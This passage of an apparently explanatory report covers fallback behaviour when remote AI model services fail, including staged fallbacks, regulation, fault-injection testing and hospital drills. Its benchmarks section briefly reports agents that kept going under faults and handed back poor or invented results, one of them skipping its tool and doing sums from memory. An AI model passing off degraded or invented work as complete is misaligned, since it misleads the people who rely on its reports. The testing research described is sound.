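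The alarm and the help line also have to keep working during an outage. Android Central listed Downdetector, a site for checking whether services are down, among the platforms that had to recover from the Cloudflare outage. During Amazon's outage, callers using its call-centre product heard busy tones or silence, and some staff couldn't sign in to answer them. A company that planned to hand customers to its staff through that product would have lost its fallback too. For the tank, a siren wired to the controller is better than an alert sent through the cloud.

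### What would settle the disagreement

Fuller accounts of outages would help most. AWS has committed to publishing a summary after any outage with broad and significant effects on customers, covering the scope, contributing factors and remedies, and to keeping it public for at least five years. Chu and colleagues found that AI providers seldom explain their incidents afterwards. Estimating β would also require the start and end times for each endpoint, and whether the fault began at a supplier and, if so, which one.

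Providers have some reason to resist publishing a list of their data centres and network companies, because it could help an attacker choose a target and leases are often confidential. They could instead give the list to large customers under a confidentiality agreement, or to a regulator that publishes only how many providers depend on each supplier.

Customers can also measure the overlap themselves, by sending a short test request to both providers every minute and logging the failures. Then, approximately,

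β ≈ (hours both were down − hours expected by chance) ÷ hours one was down

Suppose each provider was down for 50 hours in a year and both were down together for 4. Chance alone would produce about 50 × 50 ÷ 8,760 = 0.3 hours of overlap, so β, the share of each provider's downtime that comes from shared causes, is about (4 − 0.3) ÷ 50 = 7%. Incidents cluster in Californian office hours, so the chance figure should be calculated separately for each hour of the week to avoid mistaking ordinary busy periods for shared causes.

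One customer's log would be too short to give a reliable answer, because a single morning like 3 September could account for most of a year's overlapping downtime. A monitoring company could pool several years of logs covering many providers. The pooled logs would be enough for planning, since a customer without a model has the same problem whatever the cause. Choosing a better backup also requires knowing the causes. For 3 September, the most useful facts would be how much of Claude's traffic the Memphis sites were serving and how many requests reached OpenAI in the 80 minutes before its routing error.

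## Which fallback suits which risk

A company whose backup is independent of its model service still has to decide what the backup should do, and regulators give opposing advice. AESIA's *Robustness guideline*, from Spain's AI supervisor, tells makers of high-risk systems to alert the people responsible and, if nobody responds within a safe time, to shut the system down automatically. In its rule for insulin pumps, the FDA suggests continuing at a preset rate.

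Behind this is a disagreement about whether inaction or wrong action is the greater danger. Security designers usually worry more about wrong action, because an attacker can exploit a system that keeps going without its checks. People who look after patients or buildings tend to worry more about inaction, because a sick patient or a freezing house gets worse if nobody does anything. Both groups are mostly right about the systems they have in mind. Five questions settle most cases:

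1. Is there a safe state, and for whom?
2. How short is the time to harm?
3. Can somebody undo the action?
4. Can a competent person take over in time?
5. Will many units fail at once?

### How the answers point to a fallback

A safe state has to be safe for everyone the machine can affect, which rules out stopping in a traffic lane, as the robotaxis did in Wuhan. If no state is safe for everyone, the system has to keep operating by holding the last state, following simple rules, switching to a substitute model or handing control to a person.

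The choice also depends on how soon harm could occur. If it could occur within a second, only equipment on the machine can respond in time. A few minutes is enough to switch to a substitute model, and a person on site may be able to take over within ten or twenty minutes.

Doing nothing and doing the wrong thing usually cause harm at different speeds. A wrong payment does damage almost immediately, while a late one takes days, so the payment agent should start by waiting. The fall alarm should start by sending its text, because waiting is likely to cause harm sooner than a false alarm would.

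Most outages end, so if only one of the two choices is reversible, such as holding a payment, it is usually the better one while the service might still return. A choice counts as reversible only if someone can undo it before it causes harm. A nurse can stop a drip that is running too fast, but she can't remove the drug already in the patient.

A handover needs someone who is both nearby and able to do the job. Almost anyone can turn up a thermostat, but few people can read a brain scan. If nobody qualified will be there at 3 a.m., the system needs a fallback that can last until morning.

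A fallback that is harmless in one device can cause trouble when thousands use it together. Suppose 50,000 homes have heat pumps that rely on the same model service, and every pump restarts as soon as the service returns after an outage. If each draws 3 kilowatts, the electricity grid has to supply another 150 megawatts at once. Each pump could instead wait a random time of up to an hour before restarting, a delay no household would notice. A central team also can't take over most devices when so many lose service, as San Francisco's blackout showed.

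### When the better choice changes during an outage

The harm from stopping and the harm from continuing both grow with time, but seldom at the same pace. Stopping a system often does no harm until a reserve runs out, such as the warmth in a house or the stock in a warehouse, and then the harm grows quickly. A system that continues on old information is nearly right at first and becomes less accurate every hour.

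Suppose a remote model adjusts the pigment in a paint factory every few minutes as the raw materials vary. The paint isn't dangerous, so the only harm is financial. If the factory keeps using the last mix during an outage, the colour drifts and staff have to remix some of the cans. That costs $400 in the first hour, $800 in the second and so on, up to $4,000 an hour. If the factory stops, it pays $3,000 to clean the pipes and restart. It has enough stock to fill eight hours of orders, and after that it loses $10,000 an hour.

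| Length of outage | Hold the last mix throughout | Stop at once | Hold until remixing has cost $3,000, then stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $400 | $3,000 | $400 |
| 3 hours | $2,400 | $3,000 | $2,400 |
| 6 hours | $8,400 | $3,000 | $6,000 |
| 9 hours | $18,000 | $13,000 | $6,000 |
| 12 hours | $30,000 | $43,000 | $8,500 |

Holding throughout is cheaper than stopping at once for outages of up to nearly three and a half hours. Stopping at once is cheaper for outages between that length and almost ten hours. Beyond that, lost orders make holding cheaper again.

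The last column is the most useful because the factory doesn't know how long the outage will continue. In that column, the factory holds the mix until the remixing has cost as much as a restart, and then stops. Until its stock runs out, this policy never costs more than twice the better of the other two. If the stock does run out, the factory starts again on the old mix. Mathematicians call this kind of choice the ski rental problem, because a skier who doesn't know how long she'll keep skiing can rent until she has paid the price of a pair of skis, and then buy them. The median public incident lasts about an hour, so the factory would usually have its model back before it had to stop.

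This policy only works for costs that people are willing to average across outages. If continuing could injure somebody after as little as 20 minutes, the system has to switch well before then, even if most outages end sooner and the switch is expensive.

### Eight cases

The table applies the five questions to eight products. The answers assume a typical setting, and some would change in a different one.

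| System | Safe state? | Time to harm | Can somebody undo a wrong action? | Competent person in time? | Many at once? | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home heating | Off is safe in mild weather but not in a frost | Hours | Mostly | Usually the resident | Yes | Local thermostat with a minimum temperature |
| Electronic door lock | Differs for each side of the door | Seconds in a fire, otherwise longer | Not a burglary | Sometimes | Yes | Handle always opens from inside; stored permissions for entry, then locked |
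| Insulin dosing | None | Hours, sometimes less | No | The user, if awake | Yes, if dosing runs in the cloud | Preset rate and an alarm |
| Stroke alert | None, as the patient gets worse | Minutes | A false alert, yes | Yes, if a radiologist is on duty | Every hospital using it | Read all head scans first and tell staff the tool is down |
| Clinical notes | Yes, for a while | Hours | Yes, before anyone relies on the note | The doctor | Yes | Record locally; doctor writes the essentials |
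| Plant optimiser | Yes, if local controllers work | Hours | Mostly | The plant operator | Rarely | Hold targets, then return to standard ones |
| Warehouse robot | Usually a stop | Under a second near people | Not an injury | Not for a collision | The whole fleet | On-board braking, then slow travel to a parking place |
| Payment agent | Yes, for hours or days | Days | Often not | An accountant | Yes | Hold payments; a person handles urgent ones |

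Fallbacks for heating, plant optimisation and payments are fairly easy to choose, because a simple default does little harm during most outages. Clinical notes need more care, because a missing note can hurt a patient if the next doctor doesn't learn about an allergy. The doctor should write down drug changes and allergies before the patient leaves, and can check the rest against the recording later.

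The door lock is harder because people inside and outside need different things. Anyone inside should be able to leave using a mechanical handle that doesn't depend on electronics. For entry, the lock can store a list of permitted people, but a dismissed employee stays on that list until it is updated. The permissions therefore need to expire, perhaps after a day for an office and an hour for a drug storage room. After that, only a physical key opens the door from outside.

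A home for people with dementia can't let its door open freely from the inside during an outage, because a confused resident could walk out onto a road at night. The home could wire its fire alarm directly to the lock, so that a fire unlocks the door but an outage doesn't. Staff would also need to watch the door while the model is down.

Insulin dosing has no safe state, and the FDA's list of risks for insulin pumps includes both too much drug and too little. The FDA classifies the device that calculates doses and commands the pump, which it calls an "interoperable automated glycemic controller", separately from the pump. The pump still has to hold the fallback, a preset dosing rate, because it stays attached to the patient when the link fails. Too much insulin can kill within hours, while slightly too little usually does slower damage, so the preset rate, which the user's doctor should choose,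 should probably err on the low side.

A stroke tool checks scans as they arrive and moves suspected strokes to the front of the radiologist's list. *To buy or not to buy* (Omoumi, Ducarouge and colleagues, 2021), a guide to buying AI for radiology, gives stroke as an example of a situation where faster diagnosis matters. When the tool fails, scans still arrive and a missing alert looks like an all-clear, so the screen has to show that the tool is down.

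Suppose ten scans are waiting and each takes six minutes to read. A stroke patient whose scan is last in the queue waits up to an hour. If four of the ten are head scans and the radiologist reads those first, the longest wait for a head scan falls to 24 minutes, and the other patients wait a little longer. This rule needs no AI. It prioritizes many patients who haven't had a stroke, which is acceptable because each false alarm takes six minutes to read and a missed stroke can leave a patient unable to speak. The rule fails if the hospital has cut its night staff because the AI tool was sorting the scans.

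A warehouse robot that simply stops may block a fire exit or end up on a ramp with a heavy load. Its collision avoidance can't depend on a remote model, even when the service is working normally. A quarter of requests on Microsoft's platform took longer than 0.91 seconds, in which time a robot moving at 2 metres per second travels 1.8 metres. With braking and obstacle detection on board, a robot that loses its route planner can stop, wait a few seconds, and then creep to the nearest parking place at walking pace or slower. If the sensors it needs for that have also failed, it should stay where it is and sound an alarm.

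### Fallbacks in stages

Most of these systems do best with several fallbacks in sequence. The chemical tank's controller might go through three stages:

1. For the first two minutes without a valid answer, it holds the valve at its last position.
2. After two minutes, it sounds an alarm and uses the local rule that keeps the tank 60% full.
3. If the level reading stops making sense, or nobody acknowledges the alarm within eight hours, it closes the valve.

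The hold keeps the system from switching to the rule every time a message is dropped. After the hold, the rule can run for hours. The valve closes if the rule loses its sensor or runs unattended for too long.

Each fallback stage should depend on fewer things than the one before it. For the tank, the rule needs a working sensor and a valve that can move both ways, while the final stop needs only a spring. If the last stage needed the network or a particular member of staff, it could fail in the same event that made it necessary. The controller must also be able to reach the final stage from any point in the earlier ones, so the two-minute hold has to end long before the tank could overflow.

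A timer shouldn't be the only way to move to the next stage. If the level sensor fails 30 seconds into an outage, the controller should skip the local rule and close the valve immediately. Otherwise it would spend hours applying the rule to false readings.

AESIA's two steps, an alert and then a shutdown, suit software that ranks employees for promotion, which is one of AESIA's examples. They would be dangerous in an insulin pump whose user is asleep. The pump should keep delivering insulin at the preset rate while the alarm gets louder and, if the user has agreed, also goes to a relative's phone.

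### One default for each function, and who sets it

A warehouse robot that avoids people, plans routes, counts stock and answers spoken questions needs a different fallback for each task when it loses the remote model. It must keep avoiding people whenever it moves, but it can plan routes from a stored map, hold stock counts in memory and stop answering questions. With a single fallback for the whole machine, a fault in the speech service could stop the robot in an aisle, or a setting meant to keep it working could let it move without reliable obstacle detection.

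The designer should therefore answer the five questions for each function and check what the functions share. If the stored map and the obstacle detection depend on the same on-board computer, they may fail together.

Three parties could choose the default. The manufacturer knows how the machine fails, the customer knows the site, and a regulator can protect people who have no contract with either. AESIA gives the main responsibility to the manufacturer, which sets the backup and safe-failure measures. The customer has to know those measures, have trained staff, and follow the installation instructions exactly if it runs the system itself.

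That division is sensible, but a manufacturer can't foresee the conditions at every site. A frozen-food warehouse, for example, may need its robots to leave the cold store within minutes because their batteries weaken there. It would be better for the manufacturer to fix the limits that protect life, such as braking and free exit through a door, and let the customer choose a fallback within them. The customer should have to choose at installation, because otherwise a factory setting can stay in force for years, as the hold setting on GE's valve controller might.

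Omoumi and colleagues advise hospitals to find out before buying an AI tool what the supplier does during downtime, how it handles malfunctions, and whether the tool runs on site or in the cloud. They also warn that trainees may come to rely too much on AI and neglect basic knowledge, which would make them poor substitutes in an outage.

The model provider should have no say in the default, since it rarely knows what its customers' devices do.

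The regulator has to set minimum requirements for a fallback when the people who bear its risk don't get to choose it, as with the drivers behind a stopped robotaxi. China's new standard does this for stopping places.

### What the EU and the FDA require

According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be "as resilient as possible" to faults within themselves or in the environment where they operate. An outage at a model service plausibly counts as such a fault. The article doesn't require a backup, but it allows manufacturers to make a system robust by building in redundancy, for example with a backup or a fail-safe plan. It leaves the choice between stopping and continuing to the manufacturer.

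Article 15 doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as software that helps decide promotions. For AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where a product's own law already gives equal protection, and Article 15 may then apply only in part.

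A model of device already on the market by the deadline can stay on sale without meeting the new rules until its design changes significantly. A stroke tool launched in July 2028 might therefore never have to comply. It isn't clear whether replacing the tool's remote AI model would count as a significant change.

The same regulation narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which helps to decide whether AI in a product is high-risk. An AI system whose only purpose is to improve performance or convenience has no safety function, which seems to exclude the plant optimiser and most home heating. But the definition also covers any component whose failure endangers people or property. If a heating system shut down in a frost whenever its model failed, the model could arguably count as a safety component. A local thermostat would make the house safer and might also keep the manufacturer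 outside the high-risk rules.

Machines such as the warehouse robot fall under separate rules. EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, reports in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the Machinery Regulation is now the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. The Commission has until 2 August 2028 to bring matching requirements into force under that regulation.

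Manufacturers will have to wait for more detail. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies had published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk AI, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

American rules for medical devices are more specific about lost connections, at least for pumps. The FDA requires a pump to fall back to a safe rate, keep working safely when it receives data outside the specified limits, and record each connection made or lost. The clause on lost connections doesn't set a minimum time for the safe rate to last.

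The FDA's cybersecurity guidance covers a much wider range of devices but isn't binding. It counts a link to a cloud service as an internet connection, and suggests that labels describe the features that protect critical functions, such as a backup mode. It also advises manufacturers to detail any risk they pass to the user and to consider including it in usability tests. A manufacturer that relies on nurses to take over when the service fails should therefore check that they can.

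### Where experts would still disagree

Two competent engineers could answer all five questions and still choose different defaults, usually because they estimate the harms differently. For insulin, they might disagree about how long a pump should run at a preset rate before requiring a blood test. The connection records the FDA requires could help settle this if manufacturers paired them with glucose readings from before and after each gap. If glucose levels rarely left the safe range in gaps of under four hours, frequent blood test requests would annoy users without protecting them much.

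For the stroke tool, the disagreement is whether to add a cruder local model that flags far too many scans. Supporters would expect shorter waits, and critics would expect radiologists to start ignoring the flags. Hospitals could compare the time from scan to reading during outages and on ordinary nights. They would have to pool their results, because a single hospital might see only a handful of strokes during outages in a year.

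Warehouse operators could log near misses while robots drive slowly to their parking places, and compare them with accidents around robots that stopped in the aisles. For agents that fail open, the screening model can review the unchecked actions afterwards. The results give the share of actions it would have blocked during real outages, including any outages caused by an attacker.

Data won't settle how to weigh a harm a machine causes against one it fails to prevent. Courts and newspapers probably judge harm the machine causes more harshly, so manufacturers have a reason to choose stopping as the fallback even when continuing would hurt fewer people. Injuries from stopping are also harder to count. A robot that hits someone produces an accident report, but when a stroke alert never arrives, the hospital may only record that the patient was treated late.

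## How to test that the degraded mode is safe

Choosing a fallback on paper doesn't show that it will work, and engineers disagree about what would. Some think analysis and simulation are enough. Others want to cut off the model service in real operation and see what happens.

### Simulating the failure or causing it

In a simulator, an engineer can make the model service fail when the chemical tank is 80% full, the outlet pump has just stopped and the operator is at the far end of the site. Nobody would create those conditions on purpose in a working plant, but the simulator can repeat them 10,000 times overnight with small variations. Analysis can cover even more, because engineers calculate the recoverable region in a Simplex design by considering every state in their mathematical model, while a test tries only some of them.

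Live tests can also be unethical. *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown* describes emergency departments whose workload rose substantially when their records system failed. The researchers judged that a controlled experiment on such a breakdown would have been neither feasible nor ethical.

The argument for live tests is that a simulator contains only the connections its builders thought of. Amazon's support desk turned customers away in October 2025 because its account system was returning invalid responses. A simulation in which that system stopped responding would have shown the desk still working, because Amazon had planned for that case.

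Netflix popularized live testing with Chaos Monkey, which shuts down the company's servers at random, and engineers now call the practice chaos engineering. According to AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance*, developers should inject faults into their agents at least monthly, because untested claims of resilience are "just aspirations".

Live tests can cause the accident they are meant to prevent. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster happened during a test of a fallback, which was to use a turbine still spinning after a power cut to run the cooling pumps until the diesel generators took over. Staff had switched off an emergency cooling system for the test, and went ahead even though the reactor's power had fallen far below the planned level. A live test therefore needs written conditions for calling it off, and should leave every other safety device switched on.

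How much live testing a system needs depends mostly on how well its engineers know its connections. A tank control system with one sensor, one valve and a page of logic may need only a thorough simulation and a few real disconnections. An agent that uses 40 other companies' tools has connections that nobody has fully mapped, and only a real cut-off is likely to reveal them. Either way, it makes sense to simulate first, then cut off one small part of the real system, such as a single robot or ward.

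### Writing the safety claim

A test needs a claim that it could prove wrong. "The tank handles outages safely" is too vague. A better claim is that if the tank starts at most 80% full and the model service gives no usable answer for up to 72 hours, the tank will never get more than 90% full and one operator will need to visit it at most once every eight hours. This claim specifies the fault, its duration, the starting conditions, the harm and the workload.

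Hazard analysis helps engineers find the right claims to test. *The Intersection of STAMP/STPA and Chaos Engineering* (2026) starts with unacceptable losses, identifies the hazards that would lead to them, and turns each hazard into a hypothesis for an experiment. In one example, the hypothesis is that a bank's customer-service agent stays available when calls to the bank's systems time out. Testers add a 5-second delay to those calls and send the agent many requests at once. The test fails if a user sees a timeout and the bank hasn't processed the transaction. It should also fail if the user sees a timeout but the payment went through, which may be worse because the user may pay again.

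### Five faults to inject

Fault injection means deliberately causing failures to see how a system responds. Five faults cover most of what can go wrong with a remote model. The table uses the tank's earlier settings: a request every 5 seconds, an 8-second timeout, and an alarm after two minutes without a valid answer.

| Fault | How to inject it | A weakness it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | Discard every request without a reply | One part of the software has no timeout and waits forever |
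| Slow answer | Delay every answer by 7 seconds | The controller never detects a fault and acts on old readings |
| Refusal | Reject the key, or report too many requests | The controller retries immediately and prolongs the refusal |
| Malformed answer | Send an empty, cut-off or out-of-range setting | The software reads a missing number as zero |
| Flickering service | Let one valid answer through every 115 seconds | Each valid answer restarts the timer, so the alarm never sounds |

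The way a tester causes the fault determines which failure is tested. Stopping a test server usually produces an immediate error, which software handles well. Discarding the requests leaves the controller waiting, as a broken link on the internet often would. Unplugging the controller's own network cable tests a different failure from a provider outage, because the controller can detect a dead cable at once, but its connection looks healthy when a distant provider fails.

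Partial failures deserve as much testing as complete ones. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Wu, Pan and Huang, whose fault-injection tool found 20 previously unknown bugs in six mature distributed systems, all involving services that had only partly failed. Staff at King's College Hospital also lost time because their network was failing only in patches.

### Choosing the worst moment

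Testers should inject each fault when it would do the most harm. For the tank, that is just after a good answer, when the level is high and the outlet pump is stopping. For a payment agent, it is after the bank has received the instruction but before the agent has received the confirmation. For a warehouse robot, it may be when the robot is halfway up a ramp with a heavy load.

Engineers often guess wrongly when a fault would do the most harm, so a simulator should try the fault at every point in the process and rank the results. The live test can then repeat the worst few cases with a larger safety margin. For example, staff could start the tank at 50% and count the test as failed if the level passes 60%, so that a failed test would spill nothing.

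The fault also has to last as long as a real one. Many software tests make one request fail and let the next succeed, which checks the retry but never reaches the fallback. Some public incidents last more than a day, so at least one test should outlast every timer in the system.

### What to measure

Testers should record the time from the injected fault until the controller declares a failure, and the time from then until the fallback takes effect. The total must fit within the time to harm. They should also record the harm itself, such as the highest level the tank reached or the number of wrong payments.

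The measurements should come from outside the system under test. An agent that has lost track of a payment will leave it out of its own log, so the tester should check the bank's list of payments. The tank needs a second level gauge, because a test that relies on the controller's own sensor can't reveal that the sensor is stuck.

Testers should also write down each fault as they inject it, because it is hard to identify later from the record of the run. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, injected ten types of fault into five systems of cooperating agents and asked AI models to identify the fault from each run's record. The best model named the right type in 24.8% of cases, compared with about 10% for random guessing. A safety check that had wrongly let a request through was almost impossible to spot from a single record.

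Testers can easily forget operator workload because a test on one machine creates almost none. One robot that asks an operator for help gets an answer in seconds, but after a blackout it could wait in a queue for half an hour. Waymo's confirmation checks had worked in smaller power cuts before they failed in a larger one in San Francisco. A company can test the larger case without stopping any cars by sending its operators hundreds of simulated requests.

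### Testing the return to normal

A test that ends when the service comes back misses some of the worst failures. The tank's controller sends 720 requests an hour. If something between it and the model stores those requests during an hour-long outage, the model may answer all of them when it comes back, sending the controller 720 settings based on tank levels up to an hour old. If the controller applies them, the valve could open when the tank is nearly full.

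To avoid acting on old answers when the connection returns, the system should timestamp every request, and the controller should discard answers to old ones. A test of this must hold the blocked messages and then release them all together. If the test drops them instead, it will pass even if the controller would have acted on every one.

The test should also include a second failure during recovery, as happened with OpenAI's service in July 2026. A tester could restore the link for five minutes and then cut it again to check whether the controller resets its timers properly and whether staff have already stood down.

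The test should include some of the changes people make during an outage. An operator might close a valve by hand, or an accountant might pay an invoice that is still in the agent's queue. To test half-finished actions, testers can copy Xu's method of crashing a program just after an action takes effect and then replaying the request. In the emergency departments that lost their records system, staff used paper or a spreadsheet, and the researchers warned that errors could have occurred when staff later moved the data back. A hospital drill should therefore include copying the paper records into the computer and checking a sample of them.

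### What the agent benchmarks tested

Several recent benchmarks inject faults into software agents. Most break the agent's tools but leave its model running, so they provide little direct evidence about model service outages.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) ran agents through 1,280 simulated tasks such as booking flights and handling support tickets. The faults, all in tool calls, were timeouts, rate limits, incomplete data and changed data formats. Agents completed 98.75% of tasks with timeouts alone and 93.75% with rate limits alone. Some agents facing rate limits gave up when they should have waited and tried again. Each figure rests on 80 runs, so the gap is four runs and could easily be chance. The models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are also old by now.

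In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues tried to test agents with a realistic mix of faults. They collected 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 public repositories of Model Context Protocol tools and used a language model to sort the threads by type of failure. About 14,800 described a failure. The researchers then injected faults in the same proportions while two open models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, worked on 25 tasks in three agent frameworks. The full study had 1,350 runs.

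The average score for task completion fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, but the smaller model still finished 95.6% of its runs that had faults, and the larger one 91.1%. Most agents therefore carried on and produced poor answers, which is worse for safety than stopping. One agent skipped its unit-conversion tool, did the sums from memory and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task.

Iannillo and colleagues point out that public bug reports over-represent permanent faults. Only 9 of the 1,905 faults they injected were temporary or intermittent, so the study provides almost no evidence about a service that repeatedly fails and recovers.

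Multi-agent systems can also fail because of problems with the messages agents send each other. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dropped, delayed or altered these messages in 15,882 runs, and 80.2% of the runs failed. They did not interfere with requests to the model. Among the 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign of trouble. When part of a message was missing but the rest was readable, that share was 76.2%.

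The arrangement of the agents mattered more than the choice of model. Runs succeeded 53.0% of the time when evidence reached the deciding agent by two routes, and about 3% of the time when there was only one route. Changing the model turned at most 4.5% of failed runs into successes.

Zhou and colleagues also showed why the length of a fault matters. In a single-route system, their protective checks rescued all 18 runs when the fault hit only the first handover of evidence, but none when it also hit the messages sent to repair the damage.

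AgentChaos, a tool by Gou Tan and colleagues, comes closest to simulating an outage. It sits between the agent and the model and replaces the model's answers with errors, timeouts, empty replies, cut-off text, garbled text or the wrong format. It can do this once, on the first three calls, on a random 30% of calls, which resembles an intermittent service, or on every call, which resembles a full outage. Including some combined faults, the tool has 65 settings.

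According to the AgentChaos project page, agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved fewer problems on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, when AgentChaos injected faults. A system that passes work down a fixed pipeline lost 48.6 percentage points on average across the faults, and three others lost between 18.5 and 24.2. A single agent that repairs software lost only 0.87 points on a different test. Cut-off answers did the most damage, because agents retried after obvious errors but passed incomplete text along.

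The developers' table only partly supports their conclusion that an agent's robustness depends on its design and not its model. They reach it by claiming that the four systems rank the same with all four models. The pipeline is always the weakest, but EvoMAC does best with Claude and second worst with the other three models.

In the example on the AgentChaos package page, the agent receives the text "HTTP 500: Internal Server Error" as if the model had written it. In a real outage, the software would usually get an error code, which triggers retries and a switch to another model. If AgentChaos always delivers errors as in the example, an agent with good failover could score worse in the test than it would in an outage.

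*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that can delay, refuse, fail or garble the model's answer. The published experiment tested only a delay. Slowing one model call by a second in ChatDev, where several agents write software together, made the whole job take 48 seconds longer on average. The median increase was about 14 seconds, so a few very long runs pull up the average, and some of the difference may be ordinary variation between runs. In a simple system with two agents, the same delay added about one second. A test of a slow service should therefore time the whole job as well as the single answer.

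*AgentCheck* (2026) covers only tools, but its results fit the same pattern. Agents passed about nine in ten tests where a tool failed openly, and about half of the tests where the tool returned bad data.

| Study | Where the fault strikes | Does the agent lose its model? |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta | Tool calls | No |
| Iannillo and colleagues | Tool calls | No |
| *AgentCheck* | Tool calls | No |
| Zhou and colleagues | Messages between agents | No |
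| Zhang and colleagues | Mostly tools and messages between agents | No |
| Seyedghorban and colleagues | Model calls, tools and messages | Possible, but they tested only a one-second delay |
| AgentChaos | The model's answers | Yes |

These benchmarks mostly score how much work an agent completes, which is a poor measure of whether its degraded mode is safe. A payment agent that stops whenever its model fails would score close to zero in a long outage, but it might still be the safest agent in the study. Developers using these benchmarks should also count harmful actions, such as wrong payments and invented results, and set a separate limit for them.

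### Disconnecting machines

Engineers can test a machine in steps that move closer to real operation. They can first connect the real controller to a computer that simulates the tank, to test how the real software responds to the fault without any risk of a spill. Next they can fill the real tank with water and block the link to the model. Only then would they cut the link during production, with an operator standing at the hand valve.

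Some parts can be partly tested while the system is running. Plants often check that a shut-off valve isn't stuck by closing it about a tenth of the way and reopening it, which doesn't interrupt the flow. This doesn't show that the valve will close completely, so the plant still needs to do a full test during a maintenance shutdown.

A carmaker can block the radio link on a test track, then in one car on a quiet street at night with a safety driver. Cutting off 100 cars in a city centre would repeat what happened in Wuhan, so it can instead send requests from 100 simulated cars to the real control room while a few real cars lose their links. This leaves out the traffic that builds up behind stopped cars, which a traffic simulator would have to estimate.

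### Drills in hospitals

Hospitals can't switch off their systems at a busy time as a test, so they mostly rely on simulation and drills. *Simulating the overload of medical processes due to system failures* describes a computer model of a hospital that estimates how long staff could tolerate losing the imaging system. This estimate is the time to harm for a whole department, and it helps decide how good the fallback has to be. Its accuracy depends on how well the model represents the staff, which only drills with real staff can check.

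*Digital Twin–Based Virtual Hospital Platform for IT Outage Disaster Response Training* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise at a hospital in South Korea. Sixty staff at computers guided seven simulated patients through a virtual copy of the building during a simulated outage of the main hospital system. They completed all seven cases, but the organisers scored operational readiness at 80% and found gaps in user permissions and in how the emergency program classified prescriptions. The perfect completion rate is weak evidence of how staff would perform in a real outage, because the scenario assumed that the network still worked, and all 60 had been trained beforehand and were in one room.

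A larger exercise at the university hospital in Ulm, Germany, simulated the first 72 hours of a cyberattack in three hours. In *Resilienz gegen IT-Angriffe an Kliniken*, Pfenninger, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) report that the share of the hospital's units with a plan for losing their computers rose from 1.7% to 86.7% after eight months of preparation and the exercise. They concluded that the preparation did more good than the exercise.

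The work at Ulm also showed that departments would fall to between a quarter and a third of their normal capacity. The blood bank did best because it still worked mostly on paper. The building's control system would have kept running, but the hospital was planning to move it onto the same computer network, where an attack could disable it too. Even after the preparation, participants rated the hospital's readiness at only 34 on a scale from 0 to 100.

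An announced drill tests whether the plan works once people know they need it, but not whether they would notice the failure. Bae and colleagues cite a German exercise in which testers manipulated the patient monitors of 20 intensive-care nurses, and only about 60% recognised that something was wrong with the equipment. Hospital staff who rely on an AI tool may likewise not notice when its alerts stop arriving.

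Unannounced drills test this better. Stærk, Lauridsen and colleagues staged surprise cardiac arrests on hospital wards for *In-situ simulations to detect patient safety threats during in-hospital cardiac arrest*. They found almost one system error per drill, although finding errors wasn't the main aim. Most would have harmed treatment, for example by delaying it. These drills didn't involve outages, but they suggest that a few surprise drills can find faults that plans and training have missed.

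Health officials have also used actors who pose as patients. *Unannounced Drills Using Patient Actors to Evaluate Health Care Facility Readiness* (Kyaw, Foote and colleagues, 2026) describes 73 such drills for infectious diseases in the first half of 2026. A hospital could adapt the method to its stroke tool by sending through a scan from an invented patient and suppressing the alert for that scan alone. If nobody reads the scan in time, the hospital has found a weakness without putting a real patient at risk.

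Planned maintenance lets a team test the degraded mode live with little extra effort. During an announced 90-minute shutdown at 2 a.m., one hospital timed its emergency prescription system and found that orders took 18 minutes and 40 seconds on average from issue to completion. That average comes from 22 orders on a quiet night, so orders would probably take longer during a daytime outage.

According to *Resolving latent safety threats identified through in situ simulation*, some hospital drill programmes resolve most of the threats they find and others resolve few. Each weakness found in a drill needs a named person responsible for fixing it and a deadline, and the next drill should repeat the part that failed.

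### What a clean record proves

Suppose a fallback works in all 300 of its trials. It could still fail now and then, because a fallback that fails once in 100 times has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 independent trials without a failure (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Statisticians express this by saying that the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. When there are no failures, a simple approximation gives the bound:

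upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ number of trials

A 1% failure rate may be too high for a fallback that has to work 75 times a year. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean trials. A simulator could run these overnight, but they would take eight years at one live test a day. Live tests are more useful for checking that the simulator behaves like the real machine. If one of 300 trials fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 1.6%. Once engineers fix the fault, the count has to start again because the system has changed.

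The trials also have to be independent. If 300 trials consist of ten situations repeated 30 times each, and a situation gives the same result every time, there are only ten independent trials and the upper bound is about 26%. Varying the tank level, the time of day, the type of fault and the staff on duty is more useful than repeating one test.

A fallback can break after it passes its tests. The formula for safety trips also gives the share of time that a fallback is out of order, which is the number of hidden faults per year times the years between tests, divided by two. If a hidden fault arises once in ten years on average, a fallback that staff test yearly is out of order 0.1 × 1 ÷ 2 = 5% of the time. With monthly tests, the figure is 0.1 × (1/12) ÷ 2, or about 0.4%.

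Real outages also test the degraded mode, if somebody checks the logs. The tank's local rule may run dozens of times a year, so a fault in it should show up quickly. The final stage, which closes the valve, runs much less often, so finding its faults depends far more on scheduled tests. Staff should also repeat the tests after any change to the software, the sensors or the model, rather than wait for the next scheduled date.

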